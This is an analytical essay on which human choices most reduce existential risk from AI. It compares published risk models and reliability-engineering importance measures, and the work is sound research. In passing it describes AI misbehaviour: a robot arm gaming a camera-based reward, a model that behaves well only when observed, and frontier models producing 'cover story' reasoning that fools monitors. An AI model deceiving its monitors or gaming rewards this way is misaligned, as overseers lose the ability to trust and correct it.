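# Which human choices most affect existential risk from AI, and whether we can tell

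## The question and the background it needs

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the probability that AI will be a main cause of human extinction, or of some other loss from which humanity never recovers. People have long argued about how large that probability is. Those who already think it is large enough to act on also disagree about where to direct additional money, laws and skilled engineers. Each tends to believe that their own choice matters most, whether that is the science of controlling AI systems, changing how a handful of companies behave, passing legislation, or limiting how much the rest of society comes to depend on AI.

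In late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make the risk very small. He wants laws that slow development but rejects a pause, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. Representative Greg Casar replied that a slowdown is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders support a bill that would outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

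Other critics doubt that the companies are the right place to look. Karpf (2026), replying to an earlier essay by Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that profit steers new technologies and regulation determines what is profitable, so a few unregulated companies racing for market share are likely to produce the worst outcomes. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that careless builders can make things much worse and that safeguards handle most of the problems of today's systems, but he considers the industry's best practice woefully inadequate for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources and found disagreement inside the companies too. Some insiders think researchers can fix the control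 problem, while others want companies to stop training new models.

The question is pressing because AI is advancing fast and now does much of the work of developing AI. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code as of May 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, though no company has yet achieved fully autonomous self-improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks that AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that capabilities might then advance faster than the ability to monitor them, as Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model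 intelligence metric* reports. Mills's sources say that OpenAI and Anthropic both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and struggle to contain them in internal tests. Unreleased models were behind the 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

### Basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also counts a global totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow. The Black Death, which killed 200 million people by the paper's figure, was not an existential catastrophe because humanity recovered.

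Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe. Estimates for AI range from far below 1 per cent to above 50 per cent, but people who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree about which choices affect it most. Someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent can both think that longer testing would reduce it more than anything else would. Two people who both say 10 per cent may agree on nothing else. The size of the risk matters more when deciding whether a measure is worth its drawbacks. A ban that forgoes most of AI's benefits is much easier to defend if the risk is 50 per cent than if it is 0.1 per cent.

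A factor is a condition that changes the probability of catastrophe. Examples are how long a company tests a new model before releasing it and how many people could build a pathogen with an AI system's help.

A factor is affectable if people's decisions can change it in the time available. Funding for safety research is affectable, but the difficulty of the scientific problem is not, because research may reveal how hard the problem is but funding can't change it. The difficulty may well affect the outcome more than funding does, but we can't usefully advise anyone to change it. Some factors can be changed, but not soon enough. For example, universities could train a new generation of specialists in ten years, but that would be too late if dangerous systems arrived in three.

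Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a small failure of it. Researchers were training a robot arm to grasp a ball and judged its success through a single camera. The arm learned to place its hand between the lens and the ball, and the training rewarded this because it looked like a grasp on camera. This gap between what the researchers wanted and what they rewarded did little harm in a robot arm, but it would be more worrying in a system that runs a company's computer network or designs its own successor.

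### Cause, blame and leverage

People in this debate tend to conflate three questions: what would cause a catastrophe, who would be to blame, and what people could change to make it less likely.

A scenario from Hendrycks and colleagues shows how much the answers can differ. A company under competitive pressure saves money on information security, someone leaks one of its AI systems, and a person with malicious intent gets hold of it. Suppose this person then uses it to engineer a pandemic. The causes include the pathogen, the attacker's plan, the system's help and the leak. Most of the blame falls on the attacker, and some perhaps on the executives who cut the security budget. But nobody knows in advance who the attacker will be, so policy has the least influence over the person most to blame. It can much more easily influence the company's security budget and the way laboratories and governments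 screen orders for synthetic DNA, even though those laboratories and governments did nothing wrong.

Only the last of the three questions bears on where additional money, law or talent should go, but arguments about the other two are often mistaken for answers to it. Karpf's objection to Amodei is partly about trust. He does not think the head of a company that is winning the race should have so much power over how fast it goes. Someone could agree with him and still believe that what companies do affects the risk more than any law will. People also confuse cause with leverage. Hendrycks and colleagues say that controlling AI systems is a problem inherent in the technology, and that it needs a greater proportion of technical effort than the other dangers they discuss. They may be right, but a problem with a technical cause can have a non-technical remedy, such as not building the system,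 which is what Casar wants.

### Routes to catastrophe

A route is a causal path from AI to catastrophe. Writers on the subject mostly discuss five:

- Misaligned AI: a system with goals its developers did not intend gains enough power that people can no longer correct it or switch it off.
- Misuse: a person or group deliberately uses AI to do harm on a vast scale, for instance with an engineered disease.
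- Competitive races: companies or states that fear losing to a rival deploy unsafe systems, or hand them decisions that people used to make.
- Organisational failure: an accident, leak or theft at a careless developer lets a dangerous system loose, though the developer meant no harm.
- Gradual loss of control: people pass so much work and judgement to AI that they can no longer take it back, without any single disaster along the way.

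The first four are the categories of Hendrycks and colleagues, who trace them to internal, intentional, structural and accidental causes respectively. They describe the fifth as a possible result of very fast economic automation.

The routes on this list are of different kinds. Misaligned AI and misuse describe how the harm comes about. A race makes other routes more likely, and a careless developer causes harm through what a system does after it escapes or what someone does with it after stealing it. Because much of the danger on one route may have started on another, it would be a mistake to assign each route a fifth of the risk and ask which of them a given policy closes.

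### Actors and factors

When people say what most affects existential risk from AI, they usually name researchers, developers, governments or the wider society that buys AI, votes on it and comes to depend on it. But we learn little about the risk from hearing that governments matter most, for example, until someone says which condition governments would change, and by how much.

Researchers can change how reliably training produces the intended behaviour, and how well anyone can see what is happening inside a model. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, decide how long to test a model, how well to guard it against theft, and whether to release it if its safety is in doubt. Governments can make it expensive or illegal for every company at once to skip those steps. Less visibly, the wider society determines how much of its work and infrastructure will run on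 AI, and so how disruptive it would be to turn a system off. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against putting AI systems into critical infrastructure for this reason.

Developers and governments can both affect the same factor. Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and a law could require it. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic has set itself a trial waiting period of 14 days after training a new model, during which it will not use that model for research into the capabilities of the next. Amodei's legislative outline suggests a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days for the same purpose. Both measures lengthen the time between having a powerful model and using it to build a stronger one. If that delay turned out to matter enormously, the labels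 "developers" and "governments" would not help much in classifying it.

One actor can also affect several factors, sometimes in opposite directions. La Nación reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. That adds people to safety work and takes them away from making models more powerful, so if the risk then fell, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible. The company's commercial lead is a harder case, because Amodei argues that a leading company can push its rivals more strongly towards safer practices, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Thezvi accepts both claims but thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, since rivals copy the speed along with the safety practices. They disagree about the relative size of two effects of one company's conduct, and asking whether "developers"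 are the main factor would not settle that.

### Links in one chain

The candidates can also be links in a single causal chain. Suppose a company learns that a close rival will release a new model within the month, so it cuts the planned testing of its own model from eight weeks to three. A test in the fifth week would have shown that the model behaves well only under observation. The company releases the model without running that test, and people later lose control of it.

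There is a good case for calling the rivalry, the hurried testing or the decision to release the main factor, because this particular catastrophe would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. Three people could each attribute 100 per cent of the outcome to a different factor, for a total of 300 per cent, and need not be contradicting one another.

The actors could intervene at different points. A government could ease the rivalry by binding both companies to the same rules, or leave the rivalry in place and require the eight weeks of testing. The company could keep to its schedule and accept the commercial loss. Researchers do not appear in the story, but the fifth-week test is their work. If no existing test could detect the fault, eight weeks of testing would be no better than three. This is a real possibility, because according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal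 models have sometimes produced "cover story" reasoning that satisfies the people monitoring them.

Some proposals act on several links at once. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal measurements of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and urged developers to adopt it as a common standard. Reuters reports that he also wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Because the limits would be shared, no company would lose ground by observing them, which would ease the rivalry. The limits would also allow more time for testing and make the next step depend on progress in research. If such an agreement worked, researchers, developers and any government that enforced it could all fairly claim credit for the result.

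Real cases would be less tidy than a chain. In another scenario from Hendrycks and colleagues, an intense race and a weak safety culture lead a research team to mistake general gains in capability for gains in safety. Models then improve faster, which leaves less time to learn how to control them and adds to the competitive pressure that helped cause the mistake. The same rivalry can also lead to harm by more than one route. A company in a hurry may neglect security as readily as testing, and a model stolen as a result may then be misused. Easing the rivalry would make both loss of control and misuse less likely, whereas a better test for hidden misbehaviour would help prevent loss of control but not theft.

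## Models that break the risk into parts

Stories like the one about the two rival companies are easier to argue about once someone writes them down as a model. Such a model lists the conditions that lead to catastrophe and gives a rule for combining their probabilities. Asking what matters most then means asking which of those probabilities, if people changed it, would most change the probability of catastrophe.

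Take the company that cut its testing short. Suppose its new system has a 20 per cent chance of containing a dangerous hidden fault, three weeks of testing would miss such a fault half the time, and people would permanently lose control of one in ten faulty systems that passed. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If the scheduled eight weeks of testing would miss the fault only 20 per cent of the time, keeping to the schedule lowers the risk to 0.4 per cent. With three weeks of testing, better training methods that halved the chance of a fault would lower the risk to 0.5 per cent, so on these numbers the schedule matters slightly more than the research. The numbers are illustrative, and the research would matter more if no test could find the fault.

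Listing the conditions is therefore easier than ranking the factors, which also requires a probability for each condition and an estimate of how much each possible action would change that probability.

### Fault trees and decision points

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses tools from engineering to model one scenario. In the model, called ASI-PATH, people build a "seed" AI that can improve itself. The AI becomes superintelligent and gains enough power to dominate the world and cause a global catastrophe.

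The model is built on a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how a nuclear plant or another complex system could fail. The catastrophe is at the top, and the events that could combine to cause it branch out below. Logic gates join the levels. An AND gate means that every event below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If two safeguards each have an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, there is a 9 per cent chance that both fail (AND) and a 51 per cent chance that at least one does (OR).

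Near the top of ASI-PATH, six conditions must all hold:

- Self-improvement can in fact produce superintelligence.
- Someone builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains decisive power.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

All six are necessary, but people can influence some more than others. Whether self-improvement can produce superintelligence is a fact of nature. Barrett and Baum also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nothing could deter an AI that powerful. Human decisions most plainly affect whether anyone builds the system, how well people contain it and what goals they give it.

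A fault tree doesn't represent choices, so Barrett and Baum combine it with influence diagrams, in which arrows run from one event to the events it affects and some boxes stand for decisions. The model has five decisions: setting up boards to review risky research, encouraging safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using some AI systems to restrain others. Each arrow from a decision leads to a particular failure. Review boards, for example, affect whether anyone builds each type of seed AI and whether a project goes ahead without containment. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow for each type because a board might oversee a large dedicated project well but have little influence over an AI that emerges from existing networks such as the internet.

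They label some gates "AND/OR?" because they do not know which type is right. One of these gates joins the safety measures that developers build in before launch with those they take while the AI is improving itself. If either set would be enough, a funder could put everything into the easier one, but if safety needs both, neglecting either would lead to failure. With the 30 per cent figures above, the choice of gate alone changes the probability of failure more than fivefold.

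Delay is just as hard to place in the model. Building a seed AI earlier might make its self-improvement slower and easier to contain, but it would also leave less time to design safe goals. ASI-PATH includes both effects but doesn't show which is larger, because Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities. They thought many of the values were too uncertain to quantify without much more research. As a result, the model can show where each factor would act but cannot rank the factors.

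### Multiplying six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did produce a number. He examined one route, misaligned AI that seeks power, and asked how likely it was that six claims would all be true by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people.
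2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause enormous harm (Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
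6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, so the probability of the whole argument is the product of the six estimates. He arrived at about 5 per cent, which he described as highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. The product can be small even if each claim is more likely than not, and a modest change to every estimate can double it. If all six claims had the same probability, 61 per cent each would give about 5 per cent, and 68 per cent each would give about 10 per cent.

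Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total. Ranking the premises by importance therefore requires knowing how hard each probability is to halve, and Carlsmith says he does not address what interventions are available.

Another difficulty is that Carlsmith's premises do not match the things people can change. The fourth depends partly on a technical fact, how a system behaves in situations its developers did not foresee. It also depends on whether a company deploys the system at all, and his analysis of that decision covers competition, the number of actors involved and deception by the AI. A law that ended a race between companies and a technique that exposed deceptive systems could both make the fourth premise less likely, but a single probability for the premise would not show which had done more.

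Even the third premise, which looks purely technical, compares safe systems with systems that are attractive to deploy. What a company finds attractive depends partly on its customers, rivals and legal liabilities.

### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead examines how humanity could survive. It compares four layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but humanity survives as long as at least one layer stops the danger.

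| Layer | How humanity survives | Main obstacle | Strategy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Rapid recent progress, and the money and talent behind it | Very little action |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research towards extremely powerful AI | The whole world must agree, though each actor wants the benefits | Use accidents to win a ban |
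| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | Scarce resources and human plans to control AI create conflict | Cooperate with AI, so that it is content to coexist |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Ever more powerful AI needs ever more reliable safeguards | Prevent accidents and monitor AI closely |

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the total risk by judging how likely each of the four layers is to fail if the earlier ones have failed, then multiplying those probabilities. The calculation has the same form as Carlsmith's, since catastrophe happens only if every step goes wrong. With a 50 per cent chance of failure at each layer, the risk would be about 6 per cent.

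They conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in these survival stories to rule out any significant risk. The confidence needed in each story depends on the chances given to the others. If each of the four layers had a 68 per cent chance of success, the risk would be about 1 per cent. But someone who gave each plateau only a 10 per cent chance would need alignment and oversight to have about an 89 per cent chance each to reach the same figure.

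The layers also have to last, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years. A ban would have to survive changes of government and the continuing temptation to defect. They also consider a ban that permits current systems and forbids anything stronger, but worry that the line between the two would be fuzzy. More radical bans would forbid all machine learning, or even programming languages. The bill that Casar and Sanders support would be at most one country's contribution to a cultural plateau. The temporary slowdown that Amodei wants might make alignment or oversight more likely to work, but it would not itself be a layer.

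This model comes closer than Carlsmith's to separating the choices people face, since a ban, alignment and oversight require different work. Cappelen and colleagues say that people should choose their strategy according to which survival stories they find plausible. That is not quite the same as ranking factors by their effect, because someone could believe that alignment is humanity's best hope and still doubt that more effort would make it likelier. Ranking the four layers also requires an assumption about how far people can strengthen each one.

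The recommended strategies can also conflict. Cappelen and colleagues think it would be hard for humanity to agree that AI is an existential threat, but that a visible accident could help persuade people. They therefore suggest that people who hope for a ban should be ready to use accidents to build support for it. People who rely on oversight, however, try to prevent accidents. On this argument, preventing small accidents now could increase the risk later, because support for a ban may never form and oversight may then be the only protection against much more powerful systems.

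It is a serious possibility that safeguards against small accidents raise the total risk by preventing accidents that would lead to a ban. But for this to happen, an accident would have to make a lasting worldwide ban substantially more likely, not just attract attention, and governments might respond with better safety rules instead. The safeguards that prevent small accidents may also teach people how to prevent large ones. The advice is to make use of accidents that happen, not to let them happen. Whether better safeguards raise or lower the total risk depends on the size of these effects, which the four-layer structure does not determine.

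### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the wrong answer when the steps are related but the modeller treats them as independent. If two safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, they will fail together 1 per cent of the time if their failures are unrelated, but 10 per cent of the time if the same flaw always causes both to fail.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that most current models assume their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware escape detection. Correcting for such links is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. Each link also needs its own estimate,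 which may be too uncertain to improve the model.

Carlsmith avoids the error in principle, as do Cappelen and colleagues, because they judge each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have already gone wrong. This is hard to do in practice. If humanity has failed to agree on a ban, the reason may be that states and companies are racing, and a race leaves less time to solve alignment. Someone who pictures today's conditions at every step will tend to underestimate the total risk. Ranking choices is harder still, because an action aimed at one layer may strengthen another. A ban that collapsed after twenty years would count as a failed cultural plateau, but researchers might have used that time to make alignment work.

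The number of steps can distort the answer too. People are often reluctant to assign probabilities close to 100 per cent, so splitting a scenario into more steps tends to make it look less likely. Six steps at 80 per cent each give a combined probability of 26 per cent, and ten give 11 per cent. Analysts can correct for this by treating later steps as nearly certain where the earlier ones make them so, and by checking whether merging two steps changes the result. Carlsmith recognises that multi-step arguments can have such problems and includes an appendix meant to guard against some of them.

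Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, object to modelling risk as a chain of events. Older methods of hazard analysis often look for a root cause that sets off a sequence of events, so they miss feedback and causes that act throughout a system. Their examples of such causes include safety culture, competitive pressure and the judgement of an organisation's leaders. None of these is a step in Carlsmith's argument, but each could affect several of his premises. A method that counts only actions directly linked to a particular failure would undervalue them.

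Influence diagrams partly answer this objection, since a modeller can draw arrows from safety culture to every failure it affects. Loops, such as the one between competition and faster development, are harder to draw because a Bayesian network (a standard diagram of linked probabilities) does not allow arrows to lead back to their starting point. Jackson and colleagues note that modellers can represent change over time with separate entries for each period, but must then estimate many more inputs.

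### Routes outside the model

An estimate also depends on which routes to catastrophe the modeller includes. ASI-PATH has no branch for a terrorist who uses AI to engineer a disease, and Carlsmith deliberately considers only AI that seeks power. In either model, screening orders for synthetic DNA would appear to achieve little or nothing, although it might prevent a catastrophe that the model leaves out.

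The problem is worse for AI than for the machines that fault trees usually describe. According to Jackson and colleagues, the classical methods rely on engineers identifying most types of failure in advance, but general-purpose AI operates in open-ended conditions and can fail in ways nobody has listed. Existing models may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. Jackson and colleagues still consider such estimates useful for comparing interventions. That seems right for interventions that act on the same route to harm, but a model that contains only misalignment is not a fair way to compare a safeguard against misuse with one against misalignment.

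Barrett and Baum deal with omissions by adding catch-all boxes, such as "other seed AI", which keep the diagram logically complete. These boxes are less useful to anyone choosing between policies, because they would have to guess how much each policy reduces the chance of an unnamed failure.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, propose a separate list of factors for each of four routes to that outcome: misaligned AI, misuse, organisational failure and competitive deployment. They reject a single formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and all the other factors together, because a zero for any one of them would make the total risk zero. A system with no autonomy, for example, could still help someone carry out an attack.

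Capability, access to the outside world and weak safeguards appear on all four lists. Autonomy, persistence and strategic skill appear only on the list for misaligned AI. A factor can appear on every list and still contribute little to the risk, so this overlap doesn't show that safeguards are the main factor people can affect. "Safeguards" is also a broad heading that covers testing, containment, monitoring and governance, which different people control.

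Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that its damage is permanent. To calculate existential risk, they multiply the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe by the probability that permanent loss accompanies it, then add the probability of permanent loss without any such catastrophe, for instance through a gradual loss of human control.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and humanity would avoid permanent loss in 80 per cent of cases. Catastrophe then contributes 2 percentage points to the total risk of permanent loss. Now suppose a new safeguard prevents mostly the milder disasters, so that the chance of catastrophe falls to 3 per cent and humanity would avoid permanent loss in only two thirds of the remaining cases. The safeguard halves that contribution to 1 percentage point, even though recovery after a catastrophe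 becomes less likely. Anyone comparing interventions therefore has to look at their effect on the total risk.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities or ranking. They say that how much each assumption matters depends on the route, and they recommend comparing the routes behind two estimates before comparing the final figures.

The figures also refer to different outcomes. Barrett and Baum assume in their model that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith's argument ends with permanent human disempowerment. Cappelen and colleagues count a loss of human autonomy but exclude a world in which AI holds political control and leaves people largely free in their personal lives. A policy that only kept political power in human hands could therefore greatly reduce the risk under one definition and have no effect on it under another.

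### Numbers without a track record

Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe from AI, so modellers must base their inputs on other evidence. Jackson and colleagues describe problems with every available source. Standard tests of AI systems can show that a capability exists, but they are a poor guide to how often people would use it or how much harm would follow. Records of past incidents omit many events and often lack information about AI's role. Experts can supply the missing estimates, but few know both AI and the relevant field of danger well, and they too need data to base their judgements on. Some modellers have begun to use language models as simulated experts, which is cheaper but means relying on AI systems for evidence about the danger of AI systems.

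Analysts usually check a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. There is no such record for catastrophic AI risk, and the models are meant to help prevent the events that would create it. Jackson and colleagues add that small changes in poorly supported inputs can produce large changes in the result. Adding detail does not necessarily help, because a long list of guesses can look more accurate than a short one without being more accurate.

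A model can be wrong about the size of the risk and still be right about priorities. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage but both rank one intervention above another. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy, and they favour using several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Differences between the models' results help to identify the assumptions that matter. But agreement is good evidence only if the models are different enough. If they rely on the same experts or omit the same routes to harm, they may all produce the same mistaken ranking.

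Modellers can also use sensitivity analysis, varying each input to see how much the result changes. If a wide range of values for one input hardly affects the result, an error in that input matters less. If the inputs' order of importance stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, it is at least stable. Neither check can show that the model represents the world accurately.

The method has advanced furthest in narrower subjects. In one approach that Jackson and colleagues review, modellers divide a cyberattack into steps and estimate how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Experts then judge how much each figure changes when attackers have help from AI. This produces a range for expected annual damage, and modellers can use the model to find the step at which a defence would help most. The approach therefore ranks factors that people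 can affect, but only for particular kinds of attack that fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

Experiments can test some of these inputs. Researchers can give novice hackers access to an AI system, measure how much better they perform on a challenge, and compare the result with the model's estimate. Jackson and colleagues consider this kind of partial validation a promising and neglected area of research. It suits questions about what a person can do with a system over a few days or weeks. It is much harder to imagine an experiment to measure the chance that governments would maintain a ban for centuries, or that a safeguard would hold against an AI system more capable than any that exists.

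## Why the ranking depends on what "most important" means

Two people could agree on every probability in a model and still disagree about which factor matters most, because "matters most" has several meanings. The same problem arises in law. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld considered whether courts could divide responsibility for harm by comparing causes, and focused on the many things people can mean when they call one cause more important than another.

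Arguments about AI risk use at least five measures, usually without naming them:

- Marginal effect: how much the risk falls if one factor improves slightly while the others stay as they are.
- Effect over the attainable range: how much the risk falls if people move the factor as far as they realistically can.
- Share of the uncertainty explained: how much of the spread in a forecast comes from not knowing this factor's value.
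- Necessity: whether humanity would have escaped a given catastrophe but for this factor.
- Effect per unit of effort: how much a particular actor lowers the risk by spending a given amount of money, time or influence on the factor.

### One set of numbers, several rankings

The four-layer model of Cappelen and colleagues is simple enough to illustrate all five measures. In it, humanity survives if a technical plateau, a ban, alignment or oversight succeeds. They imagine an "alignment fan" who gives these layers a 10, 20, 50 and 40 per cent chance of success respectively, each assuming that the earlier layers have failed. Multiplying the chances of failure, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, gives a risk of 21.6 per cent. The calculations below are only illustrative and assume, for now, that changing one layer does not affect the others.

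Raising alignment's chance of success by one percentage point lowers its chance of failure from 0.50 to 0.49, which lowers the total risk by 0.43 points. The same improvement lowers the total risk by 0.36 points for oversight and 0.27 for a ban. (The reduction would be 0.24 for a technical plateau, but people can't do much about scientific barriers.) Alignment is therefore the most important factor by marginal effect.

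Now suppose that determined diplomacy could raise a ban's chance of success from 20 to 60 per cent, while the best possible research programme could raise alignment's chance from 50 to 70 per cent. The diplomacy would lower the risk to 10.8 per cent and the research to 13.0 per cent. This reverses the order, although the starting probabilities are the same.

Engineers who rank the parts of a machine make this distinction too. In the reliability lecture slides *Component Importance*, Rausand defines a component's "improvement potential" as the gain from replacing it with a perfect one. The four layers tie by that measure, since making any one of them perfect would bring the risk to zero. Because perfection is unattainable in practice, Rausand also defines a "credible" improvement potential, which uses the best reliability an engineer could realistically achieve. The ranking by credible potential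 depends heavily on what counts as realistic, which people on different sides of AI policy debates dispute.

In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, Northcott (2006) uses an example about corn to show how much the range of options can matter. A farmer can choose among three strains of corn and three fertilisers. Changing the strain alters the height of her plants by at most 10 cm, while changing the fertiliser alters it by up to 60 cm, so fertiliser looks far more important. But if the strains were an ancient one, a normal one and a genetically modified one, and the fertilisers were all close to average, the strain might matter more, even though nothing about how corn grows would have changed.

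Ranking by uncertainty can give yet another order. Suppose an analyst thinks a ban's chance of failure is either 0.75 or 0.85, with equal odds, while alignment's is either 0.3 or 0.7, depending on how hard the problem turns out to be. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.5. If the other two layers' chances are known, alignment accounts for about 97 per cent of the forecast's variance, a standard measure of spread, and the ban for about 2 per cent. The ban would still lower the risk more if people could raise its chance of success to 60 per cent. The analyst's confidence about how a ban would fare without a special effort is little guide to what such an effort could achieve.

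Necessity can't distinguish between the layers, because a catastrophe happens in this model only if all four fail, and success in any one would prevent it. Rausand's measure is how often a component's failure is decisive, given that the whole system has failed. For the same reason, it gives equal scores to components that back each other up.

Whether a choice was necessary also depends on what would have happened instead. Northcott discusses a story in which Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty, but Watson would have shot him if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with nobody shooting, but none compared with Watson shooting. A company that releases a dangerous model can similarly argue that a rival would have released one anyway. This may be true, but it doesn't settle whether the release was dangerous compared with no release. Northcott therefore defines the strength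 of a cause as the difference between its effect and the effect of a stated alternative, with background conditions held suitably constant. On this definition, the claim that regulation matters most is incomplete until someone says whether the alternative is no regulation, today's regulation or a company's voluntary rules.

A factor's effect per unit of effort is its marginal effect multiplied by how far one unit of effort would move it. Suppose a charity's next $100 million would raise alignment's chance of success by half a point or a ban's by a tenth of a point. Spending the money on alignment would lower the risk by 0.22 points, and spending it on a ban would lower it by 0.03. A powerful government might raise alignment's chance by the same half point through research but a ban's by a full point through diplomacy, which would lower the risk by 0.27 points. The charity should then fund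 alignment and the government should work on the ban, even if both accept the same model.

A factor that looks unpromising can also rank higher once cost is considered. PTC, an engineering-software company, notes in its guidance that a component is usually cheaper to improve early in its development, when its reliability is low, and therefore treats importance measures as guides rather than firm rules. If the same is true of AI policy, a neglected layer may be cheap enough to improve that this makes up for its smaller marginal effect.

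### Why each favourite looks decisive

Alignment ranks first on marginal effect in the alignment fan's figures because, in a model of this kind, the layer that someone thinks most likely to succeed always has the largest marginal effect.

An extra percentage point of success in one layer helps only if every other layer fails. For alignment, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43 per cent. For a ban it is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 27 per cent, because the other layers now include alignment, which is the least likely to fail. The marginal effect of a layer is the total risk divided by that layer's chance of failure, so it is greatest where that chance is smallest.

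Cappelen and colleagues also imagine a "cultural plateau fan", who gives a technical plateau a 5 per cent chance of success, a ban 30 per cent, alignment 20 per cent and oversight 10 per cent, and so estimates the risk at 47.9 per cent. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point now lowers the risk by 0.68 points for a ban, 0.60 for alignment and 0.53 for oversight. Both fans calculate correctly from their own estimates, and each finds that their own favourite matters most.

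Vatn (2021) gives a rule for this in *TPK4120*, a summary of a reliability engineering course, which is to improve the best component in a system that needs only one working component. Oddly, a component's own reliability doesn't affect how much a further improvement to it helps the system. If the alignment fan raised their estimate of alignment's chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent, an extra point there would still add 0.43 points. But an extra point for a ban would now add only 0.11 instead of 0.27, so alignment would look more decisive only because the other work would look less useful.

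People can therefore put their own field first without being biased or misunderstanding the other fields. But their ranking isn't independent evidence, since it follows directly from the probabilities they started with. To persuade someone who holds different probabilities, they would have to defend their own.

Improving the best defence has the largest marginal effect against a single danger, but the rule reverses when survival requires avoiding several dangers. Reducing the most threatening one then has the largest effect. Humanity has to avoid both misaligned AI and catastrophic misuse, for example. If the chance of avoiding one is 90 per cent and the other 70 per cent, and the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 63 per cent. Raising the 70 per cent chance by one point adds 0.9 points to that, while raising the 90 per cent chance by one point adds only 0.7.

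The ranking also depends on measuring reductions in percentage points. If they are measured as proportions instead, the four layers tie, because, as with Carlsmith's premises, cutting any layer's chance of failure by a given proportion cuts the total risk by the same proportion. Neither unit corresponds to anything a researcher or a minister does.

Even "marginal effect" needs a more exact definition if the layers depend on one another, as safeguards against AI probably do. Rausand gives three ways to calculate it: make a small change to a component's reliability, compare the system with the component working and failed, or find the probability that the component is decisive. These give the same answer if the components are independent. Miziuła and Navarro point out in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components* that they become different concepts if the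 components are dependent.

### Factors that work together

The examples so far have changed one layer at a time. Raising a ban's chance of success to 60 per cent would cut the risk by 10.8 points, and raising alignment's to 70 per cent would cut it by 8.6. Making both changes would cut it by 15.1 points, to 6.5 per cent. That reduction is smaller than the 19.4-point sum of the separate ones because in some futures either change alone would save humanity, and those futures count only once. This is an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

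Interaction can also make two factors worth more together than apart. For the hurried company in the earlier example, the fifth-week test and the extra weeks were each useless without the other, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the benefit came from each.

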